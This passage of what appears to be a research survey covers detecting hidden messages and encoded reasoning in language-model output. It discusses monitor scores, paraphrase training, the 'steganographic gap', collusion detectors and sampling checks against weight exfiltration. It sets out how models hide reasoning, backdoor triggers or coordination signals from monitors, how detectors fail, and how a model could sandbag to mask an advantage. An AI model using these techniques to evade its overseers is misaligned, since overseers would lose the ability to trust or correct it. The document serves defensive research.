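If the message isn't encrypted, Eve may be able to detect it without reading it. In the standard code, every lowercase letter begins with 011 and a space begins with 001. In the "serene lakes" text, the first word in each of the twelve groups of eight therefore has an even number of letters, and the third word an odd number. If odd and even lengths were equally likely and independent, about one clean text in 17 million would match this pattern, or one in a million if Eve also tries all eight starting points and swaps odd with even. Real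 word lengths are not that random, so the true odds would differ, but classical steganalysis looks for this kind of regularity.

### What a language-model monitor notices

Tailor and colleagues asked a language model to score each answer from 0 to 10 for unusual, suspicious or unnatural content, without mentioning hidden codes. For comparison, it also scored clean answers that the same models had written to the same requests. These are the results for the six added patterns. The AUC figures cover only Gemini's texts.

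| Pattern in the text | Texts, all models | Monitor's AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Word length, odd or even | 158 | 0.98 |
| Word initial, A–M or N–Z | 163 | 0.72 |
| Word initial as a hexadecimal digit | 146 | 0.99 |
| Word length as a hexadecimal digit | 38 | 0.93 |
| Word initial as a Base64 character | 14 | 1.00 |
| Word initial in the substitution alphabet | 187 | 0.93 |

The "serene lakes" answer makes the high figures easy to believe. It contains phrases such as "huge gains via huge news deals made now". Of its 96 coded words, 94 have three to five letters, and "a", "of", "to" and "in" never appear. Simply counting word lengths would probably flag this text too.

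But the AUC of 0.98 was computed with only 65 clean answers, and the AUC of 0.72 with only 66. A monitor that raised no alarm on 65 clean answers could still have a false positive rate as high as 4.5 percent, which would be far too high where hidden messages are rare. The perfect score for Base64 comes from only 14 stego texts and 14 clean ones. The odd-even texts and the A–M/N–Z texts also answered different sets of requests, so the patterns alone may not explain the gap between 0.98 and 0.72.

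The monitor did much worse in parts of a larger evaluation, which covered six models, eight codes and 19,200 texts. In eight of the 48 combinations of model and code, the AUC was below 0.5, meaning the monitor usually rated the clean answers as more suspicious. The lowest AUC was 0.22, for GPT-5.4-mini with sentence initials. A warden who knew this could reverse the scores and get an AUC of 0.78, so these texts may still be detectable. The clean answers in this evaluation responded to a different mix of requests, which may explain part of the reversal.

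Three of the eight low scores involved the four-bit code, in which the model chooses between "likely" and "probably", "suggests" and "indicates", "reason" and "explanation", and "concise" and "specific". Gemini followed this code correctly in all 400 answers, and the monitor gave them an average score of 0.47, compared with 2.47 for clean answers. The code fixes only four words, so the rest of the text can read normally. A program could check whether an answer contains one word from each pair in the right order. Ordinary answers probably rarely do, so this test could work well, but only if the warden knows the pairs or can find them by comparing many answers.

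A suspiciousness score is a particular model's rating of how odd a text is. It can catch a clumsy encoding, but an answer with no hidden message can also be odd, and a small payload may not make the text odd at all.

### Counting in code

Hiding reasoning is harder than hiding a phrase for a receiver, because the reasoning also has to help the model that writes it. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) tested a very simple form of hidden reasoning on 28 models. Each model answered an everyday question while counting through a sequence of numbers in the first letters of its sentences. A table in the prompt assigned a letter to each digit. Karpov turned off the models' internal reasoning where possible, so they had to work in the visible text.

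In one successful trial, Claude Opus 4.5 answered a question about whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. Its eight sentences began with D, M, T, P, C, R, F and B, which stood for the numbers 1 to 8 in that trial. The answer reads like ordinary advice.

Opus 4.5 did best with short sequences. When it had four digits to hide, it got 92 percent of them right on average, but it got the whole sequence right in only 54 percent of trials. The average fell to 78 percent with eight digits and 29 percent with 16, and no 16-digit sequence was entirely correct. Random guessing would get about 6 percent of the digits right.

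Counting needs very little reasoning, since the prompt states where the sequence starts and ends and the size of each step. When Karpov asked models to solve arithmetic problems and hide their working in the first letters of words, none of 83 trials succeeded. GPT-5.2 gave two correct final answers, but its hidden text contained no usable working, so it probably solved those problems internally.

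Some models revealed that they had been told to hide a message. In 6 of 644 counting trials, GPT-5.2 openly refused to encode anything but then encoded part of the sequence. An overseer who read the refusal would learn about the secret instruction without analysing any initials.

Karpov also told a monitor to check the answers for forced wording and patterns in initial letters, but reports encoding accuracy rather than how often the monitor caught hidden messages. The experiments only used prompting, so they don't cover codes that a model learns in training. Average accuracy across all sequence lengths rose from 43 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 55 percent for Opus 4.5. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so today's models may well do better.

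### Secrets that models try not to reveal

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, ran a related experiment on somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. They then showed the same model two stories, one written with a secret word and one without, and asked it to pick the one written with the secret. Opus 4.6 was right 80 percent of the time, although the secret word never appeared in any story. When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

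When asked to match a secret word to one of two stories, GPT-5.4 was right only 42 percent of the time, significantly below chance. Most models fell below chance when the instruction told them to avoid every association with the word. Opus 4.6 was right in only 25 percent of these cases, because it wrote stories that were so far from the secret. When it had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives off at ninety. A reader who expects this can reverse the guess and be right 75 percent of the time.

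Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret words. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, and a text that doesn't change with the secret can't carry information about it.

These models were not trying to send a message, and choosing between two stories is much easier than judging a single text with no candidates, as a warden must. The experiment also suggests that a monitor could mistake the influence of a secret for covert communication. Many companies give their chatbots confidential instructions, which may shape the wording in the same way.

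### Classical detectors on prompted text

The experiments on prompted codes so far used language models as monitors. At least one study has tested trained text detectors, though on a mixed case. In *Generative Text Steganography with Large Language Model*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a program to translate the payload into four keywords: a subject, a predicate, an object and an emotional tone. GPT-4 then wrote a sentence around them. To decode the message, the recipient asks GPT-4 to identify the keywords, and the sender checks in advance that this works.

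The researchers trained three detectors on 10,000 sentences with hidden messages and 10,000 without, all from the same language model, and tested them on 1,000 of each. The detectors were 51.55, 49.20 and 50.00 percent accurate, no better than guessing. According to Yan and colleagues, one of the three, LS-CNN, is among the five detectors that designers of hiding methods use most often.

The comparison is fair because the clean sentences also came from a model, but the payload may be much smaller than the 64 bits per sentence that Wu and colleagues count. The lists contain 16 subjects, 16 predicates, 16 objects and three tones, which allow only 12,288 combinations, so the keywords can carry at most about 13.6 bits. The rest must reach Bob through information that he and Alice share separately. GPT-4 was also free to choose all the other words, while the odd-even pattern restricts every word.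 The detectors that failed on the keyword sentences might therefore still work on Gemini's texts.

*STEGOGUARD-LM* comes closer to a classical test of word-choice codes, although a program rather than the model substituted the synonyms. Its detector uses perplexity and related statistics from two small language models to measure how probable the wording is, and the system rewrites the answers it flags. When the system rewrote every answer, it stopped 103 of 104 messages hidden in synonyms. With the detector set to keep false alarms low, it stopped only one. A more sensitive setting stopped more messages but also altered 35 of 104 clean answers. The detector rarely triggered rewriting, presumably because a good synonym barely changes how probable a text is.

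A monitor can also compare many messages instead of judging each one separately. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring whether agents' messages predict outcomes that they should not, such as which of several competing bidders wins an auction. The test repeats the measurement many times with the agents' identities shuffled, to estimate how much of the predictive power could be chance. It requires neither the secret code nor access to the models, and it could in principle detect a few bits spread over many harmless-looking messages. The paper's results are placeholders for experiments still to come, so the method's accuracy is unknown.

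## Can encoded reasoning be found in a reasoning trace?

A model that encodes its reasoning is both the sender and the receiver of the hidden message, so the message doesn't have to reach anyone else. When researchers prompt a model to use a code, they can also get answers without hidden messages by leaving out the instruction to hide something. They can't do this if the model learned its code in training, because there is no such instruction to remove.

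### The missing reference distribution

Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting clean traces for comparison is circular, because an overseer must already be able to recognise the traces that hide something. Drawing more traces from the same model doesn't help. A learned code is part of the model's next-token distribution, so fresh samples may contain it too, in which case a comparison would show no difference.

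Overseers often fall back on judging whether a trace looks strange, for instance with a suspiciousness score from another model. Anwar and colleagues object that this can produce both false positives and false negatives. They reproduce a passage from OpenAI's o3 worded so unusually that it is unclear whether the model was encoding its reasoning or just writing oddly, since training can leave harmless quirks in a trace. Hidden content can also look entirely normal, and under a perfectly secure scheme it always does. In *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought* (2025), McCarthy and colleagues penalised certain strings in reasoning traces, and models substituted other strings while solving the task in the same way.

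The argument is weaker if the overseer has an earlier version of the model. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of a model at various points in its training. If the model learned a code during reinforcement learning, traces from a checkpoint saved before that stage won't contain the code. For example, if the earlier checkpoint writes "Heads" when it reasons about coin flips and the later one writes "Sun", a simple word count would reveal the change.

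But training changes a model's writing in many other ways. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. A detector that used an earlier model's traces as its clean examples would probably flag much of this text even if it hid nothing. Image detectors also produce false positives when the photographs come from an unfamiliar source.

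A small change in style can easily mask a code. Suppose that after training, a model uses the word "so" for 2 percent of its tokens instead of 1 percent. The KL divergence between the old and new frequencies is about 0.0045 bits per token. Suppose the model also hides one bit in one token per thousand, at positions where the two possible words have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. As in the earlier example, each of those tokens adds 0.19 bits of divergence, which averages 0.00019 bits per token. The harmless change in style therefore produces more than twenty times as much divergence as the code, even though the code hides ten bits in a trace of 10,000 tokens.

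The overseer also has to know that the checkpoint is early enough to predate any code. Training usually has several stages, and a code could start in any of them, so this is a milder form of the same circularity. An earlier checkpoint is still useful for listing words and patterns that have since become more common. To find out whether any of them carries reasoning, the overseer has to look at how the trace affects a model that reads it.

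### Training on paraphrased traces

If a model relies only on the meaning of its trace, a paraphrase with the same meaning should work equally well. To test this, a second model can rewrite each paragraph before the first model continues. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger (2025) tried this informally and found that the interruptions alone hurt performance. Telling Claude to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a standard set of maths problems, by 7 percent.

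Roger therefore moved the paraphrasing into training. He took 10,000 traces in which an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved maths problems correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite them in a more standard style. He then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. Each copy learned to write its own traces, so Roger tested them without a paraphraser.

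Suppose, for example, that the model uses a bulleted list to store a 0 and a numbered list to store a 1, then checks which type it used later in the trace. If the paraphraser turns every list into bullets, or picks a type at random, the stored bit is lost. A copy of the model trained on the paraphrased traces can't learn the code from them, so if the code helped the model solve problems, the copy should solve fewer.

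The two copies were almost equally accurate on MATH. Both needed their reasoning text, since a copy trained to answer with an empty trace did poorly. A copy of a smaller model also did poorly when trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. The counting test checked whether extra tokens alone would help, since they give a model more room for computation even when the words mean nothing. Four weaker base models also showed little difference between original and paraphrased traces, though they all scored much lower.

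In the discussion below the post, Roger turns this result into a rough upper limit. If paraphrasing destroys a share *s* of a code's benefit and accuracy falls by *g*, the code's whole benefit is at most

*g* / *s*.

Roger assumes that the paraphrases destroyed at least a fifth of any code in the wording. Under that assumption, a code added at most about 7 percentage points to accuracy, which corresponds to a measured drop of about 1.4 points. Reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so at most a small part of that gain would come from a code. A drop of 5 points in a new model would worry Roger much more, because up to 25 points, about half of the gain, could then come from a code.

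Nobody has measured *s*, though, and the limit depends heavily on it. If the paraphrases destroyed only a twentieth of the code, a drop of 1.4 points would allow a benefit of 28 points. The true drop could also be 3 or 4 points, because with 1,500 answers from each copy, chance typically shifts the measured difference between them by one or two percentage points.

Several other things could produce a misleading result:

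- A paraphraser may change the code without destroying it. If it consistently swaps bulleted and numbered lists, the copy can learn the code with the two symbols reversed. A code in the meaning of the text, such as the choice of which case to check first, would probably survive as well.
- The copy trained on the original traces may fail to learn the code from 10,000 examples. The two copies would then score alike even though the original model used a code, as Anwar and colleagues point out.
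- The paraphraser may damage ordinary reasoning. In one of Roger's examples, Claude had correctly computed an answer of −2 and decided to double-check it, and the paraphrase announced "This is wrong" before the check. A drop in accuracy after such changes would not be evidence of a code.
- Paraphrases in an unusual style may be harder for a base model to learn. Roger tried to limit this by asking for plain English and common formatting.

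Deleting words at random is a cruder way to break a code, and it was less informative. In one of the weaker base models, removing 5 percent of the words from the training traces lowered accuracy slightly, and removing 20 percent lowered it a lot. Accuracy fell about equally for original and paraphrased traces, which suggests that the broken sentences themselves lowered the copies' accuracy.

The task also limits what we can conclude from the result. The traces came from maths problems, and Claude had a fairly generous thinking budget, so it had little reason to compress its reasoning. Roger agreed that the experiment would be worth repeating with a smaller budget. The result is still evidence against the idea that even mild pressure to be brief would quickly make models abandon English for something more compact.

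Anthropic later used the method on Claude Opus 4.6, whose February 2026 system card has a section called "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that training on paraphrased traces did not hurt performance. As of April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other frontier developer that had publicly reported an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

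This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 did not need a fragile code in its wording to do the tasks in the test. It does not rule out encoded reasoning, since the test could miss a code that survives paraphrasing or one that the base model fails to learn. The result also does not show that the same is true of later models such as Mythos 5, whose traces are denser.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues compare how much different models benefit from reading the same unaltered trace. Suppose a trace contains encoded hints for passing a difficult set of software tests. A model that can decode the hints will pass more tests after reading the trace. An equally capable model that can't decode them will benefit less. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two benefits.

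To measure it, an overseer chooses a task with known answers and gives it to two models, once with the trace and once without. One is the suspect model, which Anwar and colleagues call the Receiver. The other is a trusted outside reader, which they call the Sentinel. With U for a model's average score on the task, such as its accuracy, the benefit of the trace to each model is

I = U(with trace) − U(without trace),

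and the gap is

Δ = I(suspect) − I(outside reader).

Here is an example with made-up figures:

| Model | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Outside reader | 35% | 55% | 20 points |

The gap is 30 percentage points. Comparing only the scores with the trace would give 35, but 5 of those points come from the suspect's better performance without it. Dividing the gap by the suspect's benefit gives the normalised gap,

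1 − I(outside reader) / I(suspect),

which is 1 − 20/50, or 0.6. In other words, the outside reader misses 60 percent of the benefit that the suspect gets from the trace. A normalised gap of 1 means that the trace doesn't help the outside reader at all.

Formally, U is the best score that any decoding strategy available to the model could achieve. The experiments estimate U by prompting each model and averaging over many traces. Both models must answer without writing any reasoning of their own, so that the benefit comes from the trace they were given.

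The measure needs no reference distribution because it doesn't depend on how the trace looks. In principle, it can work even when a code is perfectly secure, as long as reading the message improves the suspect's performance. Payload size also matters much less than in classical steganalysis, since a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines the answer, while a long message that is irrelevant to the answer produces none.

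The gap combines four accuracies, each with some sampling error. If each accuracy comes from *n* independent questions and is near 50 percent, chance typically moves the gap by about 1/√*n*, which is 5 percentage points with 400 questions and 1 point with 10,000. A test on a few hundred questions can therefore detect a strong code but not a faint one.

### Ciphers and codewords

Anwar and colleagues first tested a case where they controlled exactly how much the outside reader could understand. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, generated traces for school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and puzzles about coin flips. The suspect received its original trace, while the outside reader received a version in which each word had a set chance of being in Rot13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and turns "heads" into "urnqf".

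With the same model in both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were. With a smaller outside reader of 3 billion parameters, the gap was negative when few words were in cipher, because the small model was worse at the problems and so had more to gain from a readable trace. The researchers did the encoding themselves, so the experiment shows that the measure responds sensibly to a known loss of readability, but not that a model had hidden anything.

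In the coin-flip experiment, the models wrote the codewords. Each puzzle describes a series of flips relative to one another, and the solver has to work out how the last coin landed. The researchers trained three models with reinforcement learning. One wrote in ordinary words, another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. These are some of the normalised gaps:

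| Codewords in the trace | Codewords the outside reader knew | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, East, Moon, West | None | 0.92 |
| Sun, East, Moon, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 0.70 |

The four-word code raised the accuracy of the model that used it by 52 percentage points. The normalised gap of 0.92 implies that a reader without the codebook gained only about 4 points. When the suspect model and the outside reader were the same model, the gap was close to zero, as it should be.

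The outside reader did not know two of the codewords in both of the lower rows, yet the gaps are very different. A reader who knows "Sun" and "Moon" can probably infer the other pair from how the words alternate in the trace. The overseer therefore has to measure how much a reader will miss, because the number of unfamiliar words is a poor guide to it.

Outside readers also did better when the researchers made them think for longer by repeatedly adding the word "Wait" to their reasoning. As the readers used more tokens, the gap shrank, and they more often stated explicitly that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails. A two-word code is easy to break, so this result may not carry over to a richer one.

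For a more realistic case, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 traces written in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model had to solve a programming problem and secretly add a backdoor, a piece of code that activates when it receives a particular input. The outside readers then tried to recover that input from the trace. The researchers excluded any trace that contained the input in plain text.

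The gap grew steadily with the number of training examples for every outside reader tested. But readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than readers based on GPT-5, although GPT-5 is the newer model. GPT-4.1 may decode a cipher more easily when a copy of itself wrote it. GPT-5 may also have stricter safeguards that make it less likely to try to extract the secret, in which case part of its gap would reflect those safeguards instead of an inability to read the trace.

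The gap can also serve as a training target. The researchers trained a small paraphraser to rewrite the coin-flip traces, rewarding it for a small gap and penalising it when the suspect's answer changed. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the traces more useful to the outside reader, exposing hidden content that an ordinary paraphrase test tries to destroy, and the suspect could still use the traces. A paraphraser trained without the gap in its reward didn't manage this.

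### A code that anyone can read

The last experiment used loan applications in which English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. Qwen-2.5-7B summarised each application and then predicted the decision from its summary. The training penalised explicit mentions of nationality and rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. The trained model reached about 90 percent accuracy, while a fair rule that compared income with expenses would have reached only 70 percent, so the tone of the summaries carried information.

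The untrained base model served as the outside reader. With the summary, both models predicted the loan decision correctly about 88 percent of the time. The trained model's accuracy rose by 11 points and the outside reader's rose by twice as much, which gives a normalised gap of −1. The gap was not positive because any capable model can tell a favourable summary from an unfavourable one.

The researchers also tested whether the models could name the applicant's nationality. Neither model gained anything from the summary, so the gap was zero. An overseer looking only for a positive gap would have passed a system that rejected applicants because of their nationality. The steganographic gap measures whether a trace helps the suspect more than it helps an outside reader, and text that anyone can read can still support a harmful decision.

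More training might have changed the result. Anwar and colleagues took the idea for the task from a 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. The model in that experiment also began with a code based on tone, but after many more training steps it switched to a private code, and a positive gap appeared between it and a base model. A single test early in training could therefore miss a code that develops later.

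### When an overseer can use the gap

Anwar and colleagues set three conditions. The overseer must be able to intercept the trace and replay it to both models. The models' responses must be testable in a controlled setting, without causing real damage. Finally, the hidden content must affect behaviour during the test, because a model that acts on a message only months later will show no gap when tested.

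A developer can usually meet these conditions for its own reasoning models, since it has the full traces and can run them in an isolated environment. A customer who receives only a summary can't replay the original wording. The timing condition is harder to check, even for a developer, because the developer may not know what would trigger the hidden content.

An outside reader that is too weak may fail to follow ordinary but difficult reasoning, and the gap will look like evidence of a code. An earlier checkpoint of the suspect model is a natural choice because it has much the same background and may predate the code, but it could struggle with the later model's dense jargon. Anwar and colleagues recommend testing several readers of different ability. A gap that persists with highly capable readers is better evidence of hidden content than one that disappears when the reader improves.

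The task matters just as much. The researchers applied Rot13, which changes letters but not digits, to traces whose calculations were left in digits. When the task was to find the answer, the gap stayed near zero because the numbers were enough. The researchers had also inserted remarks showing awareness of being evaluated into some traces. When the task was to detect those remarks, the gap rose sharply as more words were in cipher. An overseer who had tested only for the answer would have considered the same traces readable.

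Anwar and colleagues suggest running tasks that cover the harms that most worry an overseer. This helps, but every task needs known answers, and nobody can list every purpose that hidden reasoning might serve. They also propose versions that need no known answers, such as comparing how the suspect and the outside reader continue from the same trace. An overseer could then easily mistake differences in style or ability between the two for a code.

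A suspect model might also hide its advantage by doing badly on purpose. To do this without attracting attention, it would have to benefit from the trace about as much as the outside reader does, since ignoring the trace would make its performance suspiciously poor. An overseer can make that amount harder to guess by keeping the outside reader secret or using several at once.

The experiments support using the gap as a measure when the code is strong and the overseer knows what it might be for. All of the positive gaps came from codes the researchers had introduced, and the tasks were much simpler than those current agents perform. It is still unknown how well the gap would reveal a code that a frontier model developed on its own.

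### Testing for the ability to reason in code

An overseer could also test whether a model can produce encoded reasoning at all. If it can't, there is less reason to search each trace. On 4 December 2026, Shiromani and colleagues proposed such a test in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The test relies on transfer learning, in which training on one task changes performance on another. They published their code and results so that others can repeat the work.

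Testing whether a model can reason in code doesn't show whether a particular trace contains a code, because the model may have the ability and never use it. A positive result would justify closer checks, such as measuring the steganographic gap, and a reliable negative result would make ordinary trace monitoring more trustworthy. The reliability of a negative result depends on how many kinds of code the test can detect.

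Most evidence about models' ability to hide reasoning comes from prompting. According to Karpov, to hide its reasoning a model must compute an intermediate result and, at the same time, fit it into a coherent answer to an unrelated question. After the counting tests, Karpov concluded in February 2026 that agents did not yet need monitoring for steganography. But a model that fails a prompted test could still learn the skill in training. GPT-4.1 learned to write its reasoning in cipher from a few thousand examples.

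### Covert coordination among agents

Paraphrase tests and the steganographic gap both require access to the suspect model. When several companies' agents trade or work together on a shared platform, no overseer can run all their models. Ghanem proposes a detector that checks whether messages predict outcomes they shouldn't. It needs only a record of the agents' messages, tool calls and timing. Suppliers' agents might need only one to three hidden bits per round to secretly decide who wins each round of an auction, and every bid could look reasonable.

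The main signal is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. Suppose two suppliers win equally often, and one of them writes either "firm offer" or "final offer" in each bid. If both phrases are equally common and the phrase predicts the next round's winner 75 percent of the time, it carries about 0.19 bits of information. An honest supplier shouldn't know who will win next time, so a reliable connection between the phrase and the winner would be suspicious.

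Twenty rounds would not be enough to establish a connection between a phrase and the results. An unrelated phrase would match at least 15 of 20 winners about 2 percent of the time, so if the overseer checks 1,000 phrases and patterns, around 20 of them will match that many by chance. This is why Ghanem's detector includes the shuffling test. It also checks for changes in word frequencies, timing and tool use.

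Shuffling identities works only if honest agents are interchangeable. A supplier with low costs may win more often and also write differently from its competitors, so its writing would correlate with its wins even without collusion. The detector also sets its alarm threshold from control episodes in which the agents have no incentive to collude, and a false positive rate of one in 1,000 requires about 1,000 such episodes. In a simulation, the researcher decides which agents collude, but in a real market the overseer would again have to know which examples were free of collusion.

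Ghanem uses Cachin's model to derive a limit for any detector with the same information. If α is the false positive rate and ε the KL divergence between innocent and collusive behaviour, the share of collusion that a detector catches is at most

α + √(ε/2),

with ε in natural units, or nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. At a divergence of 0.005 nats and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector can catch no more than 6 percent of cases. If it sees only half of the colluding agents' messages, the available divergence falls by at least half under the same assumptions, and the limit drops to 4.5 percent.

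Ghanem concludes that below a certain rate of hidden communication, detection is no better than chance. This holds only for a limited number of observations, unless the coordination leaves no statistical trace. Over 100 independent rounds, 0.005 nats per round adds up to 0.5, and the limit rises from 6 to 51 percent. Agents could exploit this by spreading a message over several sessions if the overseer analyses each one separately. Ghanem suggests linking the records through stable agent identifiers so that weak evidence can accumulate.

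The limit is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on any experiment. There is no comparable support for the detector itself, since the accuracy figures in the paper are placeholders. Ghanem also describes two rival detectors that work without access to the models. *Audit the Whisper* uses mutual information too, but its tests covered a fixed family of codes and agents without tools. *Colosseum* looks for collusion in the outcomes, by measuring how far the agents' choices depart from what would have served the group best. (A third, NARCBench, reads the models' internal activations, which one company can't do to another's agents.)

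Agents can also coordinate without unusual wording, by choosing which true statements to make. A reviewer's agent could mention a paper's clear figures to signal an ally to raise the score, and mention its sound statistics otherwise. Both remarks may be accurate and natural. Ghanem considers this the hardest case for a detector that relies on wording, timing and tool calls. An overseer would be more likely to notice that the same reviewers keep favouring one another.

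## What can a detector find with access to the model itself?

A company that runs its own language model can recompute which tokens the model should have sampled. This can expose an outside program that steers the sampling, even if the text is statistically indistinguishable from the model's normal output. The company can also record the model's activations during generation, which can help when the model itself has been trained to hide messages.

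### Recomputing the tokens

A sampling program takes its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. Suppose the seed gives 0.62 for the word after "The train was". "Late" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.5, "full" those from 0.5 to 0.75 and "early" the rest, so a program that samples normally must write "full". If it wrote "early", something interfered with the sampling, even though "early" is an ordinary word there.

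A perfectly secure scheme keeps every word at its usual frequency, but it can't write the prescribed word every time and still carry a message. If Alice replaces the prescribed random number with encrypted bits, her word matches the prescribed one with probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16, or 3/8. Over ten such positions, all her words would match in only about one in 18,000 texts.

This doesn't contradict the security proofs, which assume that Eve doesn't know the random numbers an honest program would have used. If she doesn't have the seed, the next word has 1.5 bits of entropy, and Alice can use all of it. Knowing the seed reduces that entropy to nearly zero, which leaves almost no room for a payload.

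Checking a text takes less computation than generating it. The checker runs the model once over the prompt and the finished answer, which gives the next-token distribution at every position. Because each distribution depends on the tokens the server sent, one mismatch doesn't affect the later comparisons.

Honest servers also produce mismatches, because rounding differs between runs and slightly shifts the probabilities. The checker can estimate how likely rounding is to explain each mismatch from how close the random number is to a boundary between words. If rounding typically moves the boundaries by 0.01, it has about a 16 percent chance of turning "full" into "early" when the random number is 0.74, and practically no chance when it is 0.62.

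### A limit on stolen data

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, applied this check to an attacker who has taken over a server and wants to smuggle out the model's parameters inside its answers. They define security through a game:

1. The attacker receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the stolen parameters, and the seed for the next answer.
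2. The attacker writes an answer of limited length.
3. A warden who also has the seed either flags the answer or lets it through.
4. If it gets through, an accomplice tries to reconstruct the string from it.

Pure guessing succeeds with probability 2^(−*n*). The warden is (α, ε)-secure if it flags at most a fraction α of honest answers and no attacker beats guessing by more than ε.

If the warden would accept only M different answers, the choice among them can convey at most log₂ M bits. A choice between two acceptable tokens therefore conveys at most one bit, and a position with only one acceptable token conveys nothing. In the experiments, rounding left the token undetermined at only about 2 percent of positions. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, an answer could carry up to about 0.02 bits per token.

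Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. Their imperfect estimate of the rounding error gave about 0.1 percent of correctly sampled tokens the worst possible score, so they also looked at each token's rank in the model's list. They call a token with a bad score "suspicious" if it is among the model's top eight and "dangerous" if it ranks lower.

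For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. That maximum, about 16 bits per token, assumes the attacker chooses freely from the whole vocabulary, which would produce gibberish. Entropy, which averaged 1.15 bits per token in Gaure and colleagues' Llama-7B data, would already limit an attacker who wanted normal-looking text. Half a percent of 16 bits is 0.08 bits, so the check would slow that attacker by a factor of about 14.

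The paper gives two different false positive rates for this result: 10⁻² (one in 100 tokens) in the abstract and 10⁻² percent (one in 10,000 tokens) in the list of contributions. If errors were independent, the first rate would produce at least one false alarm in 99 percent of honest 500-token answers, and the second in about 5 percent. Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how to combine the token scores into an alarm.

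### Combining evidence from many answers

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. It gave a false alarm on nearly every stream of 250 honest answers. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, because that thief always chose from the model's most likely tokens, which count as "suspicious" at worst.

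Their own test keeps a running score. Suppose a certain kind of mismatch occurs in 10 percent of honest answers. The score starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by 2.8 after an answer with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after an answer without one. For honest traffic the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If every answer from a compromised server contains the mismatch, the score passes 200 after six answers. The real test averages seven such scores, which differ in how clearly the prescribed token had to beat its nearest rival for a mismatch to count. Allowing for errors in estimating the honest rates, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

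The researchers also tested a thief who knows the seed and changes a token only where two candidates are nearly tied. The last column shows the share of streams detected within 250 answers at the highest rate tested.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Honest answers with a mismatch | Median answers before alarm, thief without seed | Caught, thief with seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41% | 6 | 100% at 0.036 bits per token |
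| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79% | 9 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87% | 10 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 75% | 14 | 0% at 0.030 |

No honest stream set off an alarm. But the researchers built the streams by resampling a limited set of answers, so 1,000 streams are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials. The guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and software stay the same as when the operator measured the honest rates.

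The thief who knows the seed does best on the two models with the most frequent honest mismatches. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 128-bit key would take only about 4,200. The check is therefore much better at protecting a model's parameters than a short secret such as a password.

### What the check has to trust

The operator needs a checking machine that the attacker hasn't also taken over, and a complete, unalterable record of every prompt, answer and seed. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't send signals by other means, such as the timing of answers. An operator who checks only some of the traffic must select it secretly and at random. If 1 percent of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

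A cryptographic proof that the server ran the right computation could reduce the need for a trusted checker, but producing one is still very slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that, in a test with Llama-2-70B, it took 13.9 hours to run the model once and produce a proof covering five of the computation's 163 parts. Checking the proof took 46 seconds.

The seed also has to come from a source the attacker can't influence. In *Steganography Without Modification*, Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) hid a 32-bit message in the seed and generated the text with ordinary software. A receiver with the same model and prompt tries all 4.3 billion seeds and keeps the one that fits every token. This search recovered the message from 84.5 percent of texts of up to 500 tokens. The rate was only 57 percent for computer code, where the next token is often nearly certain.

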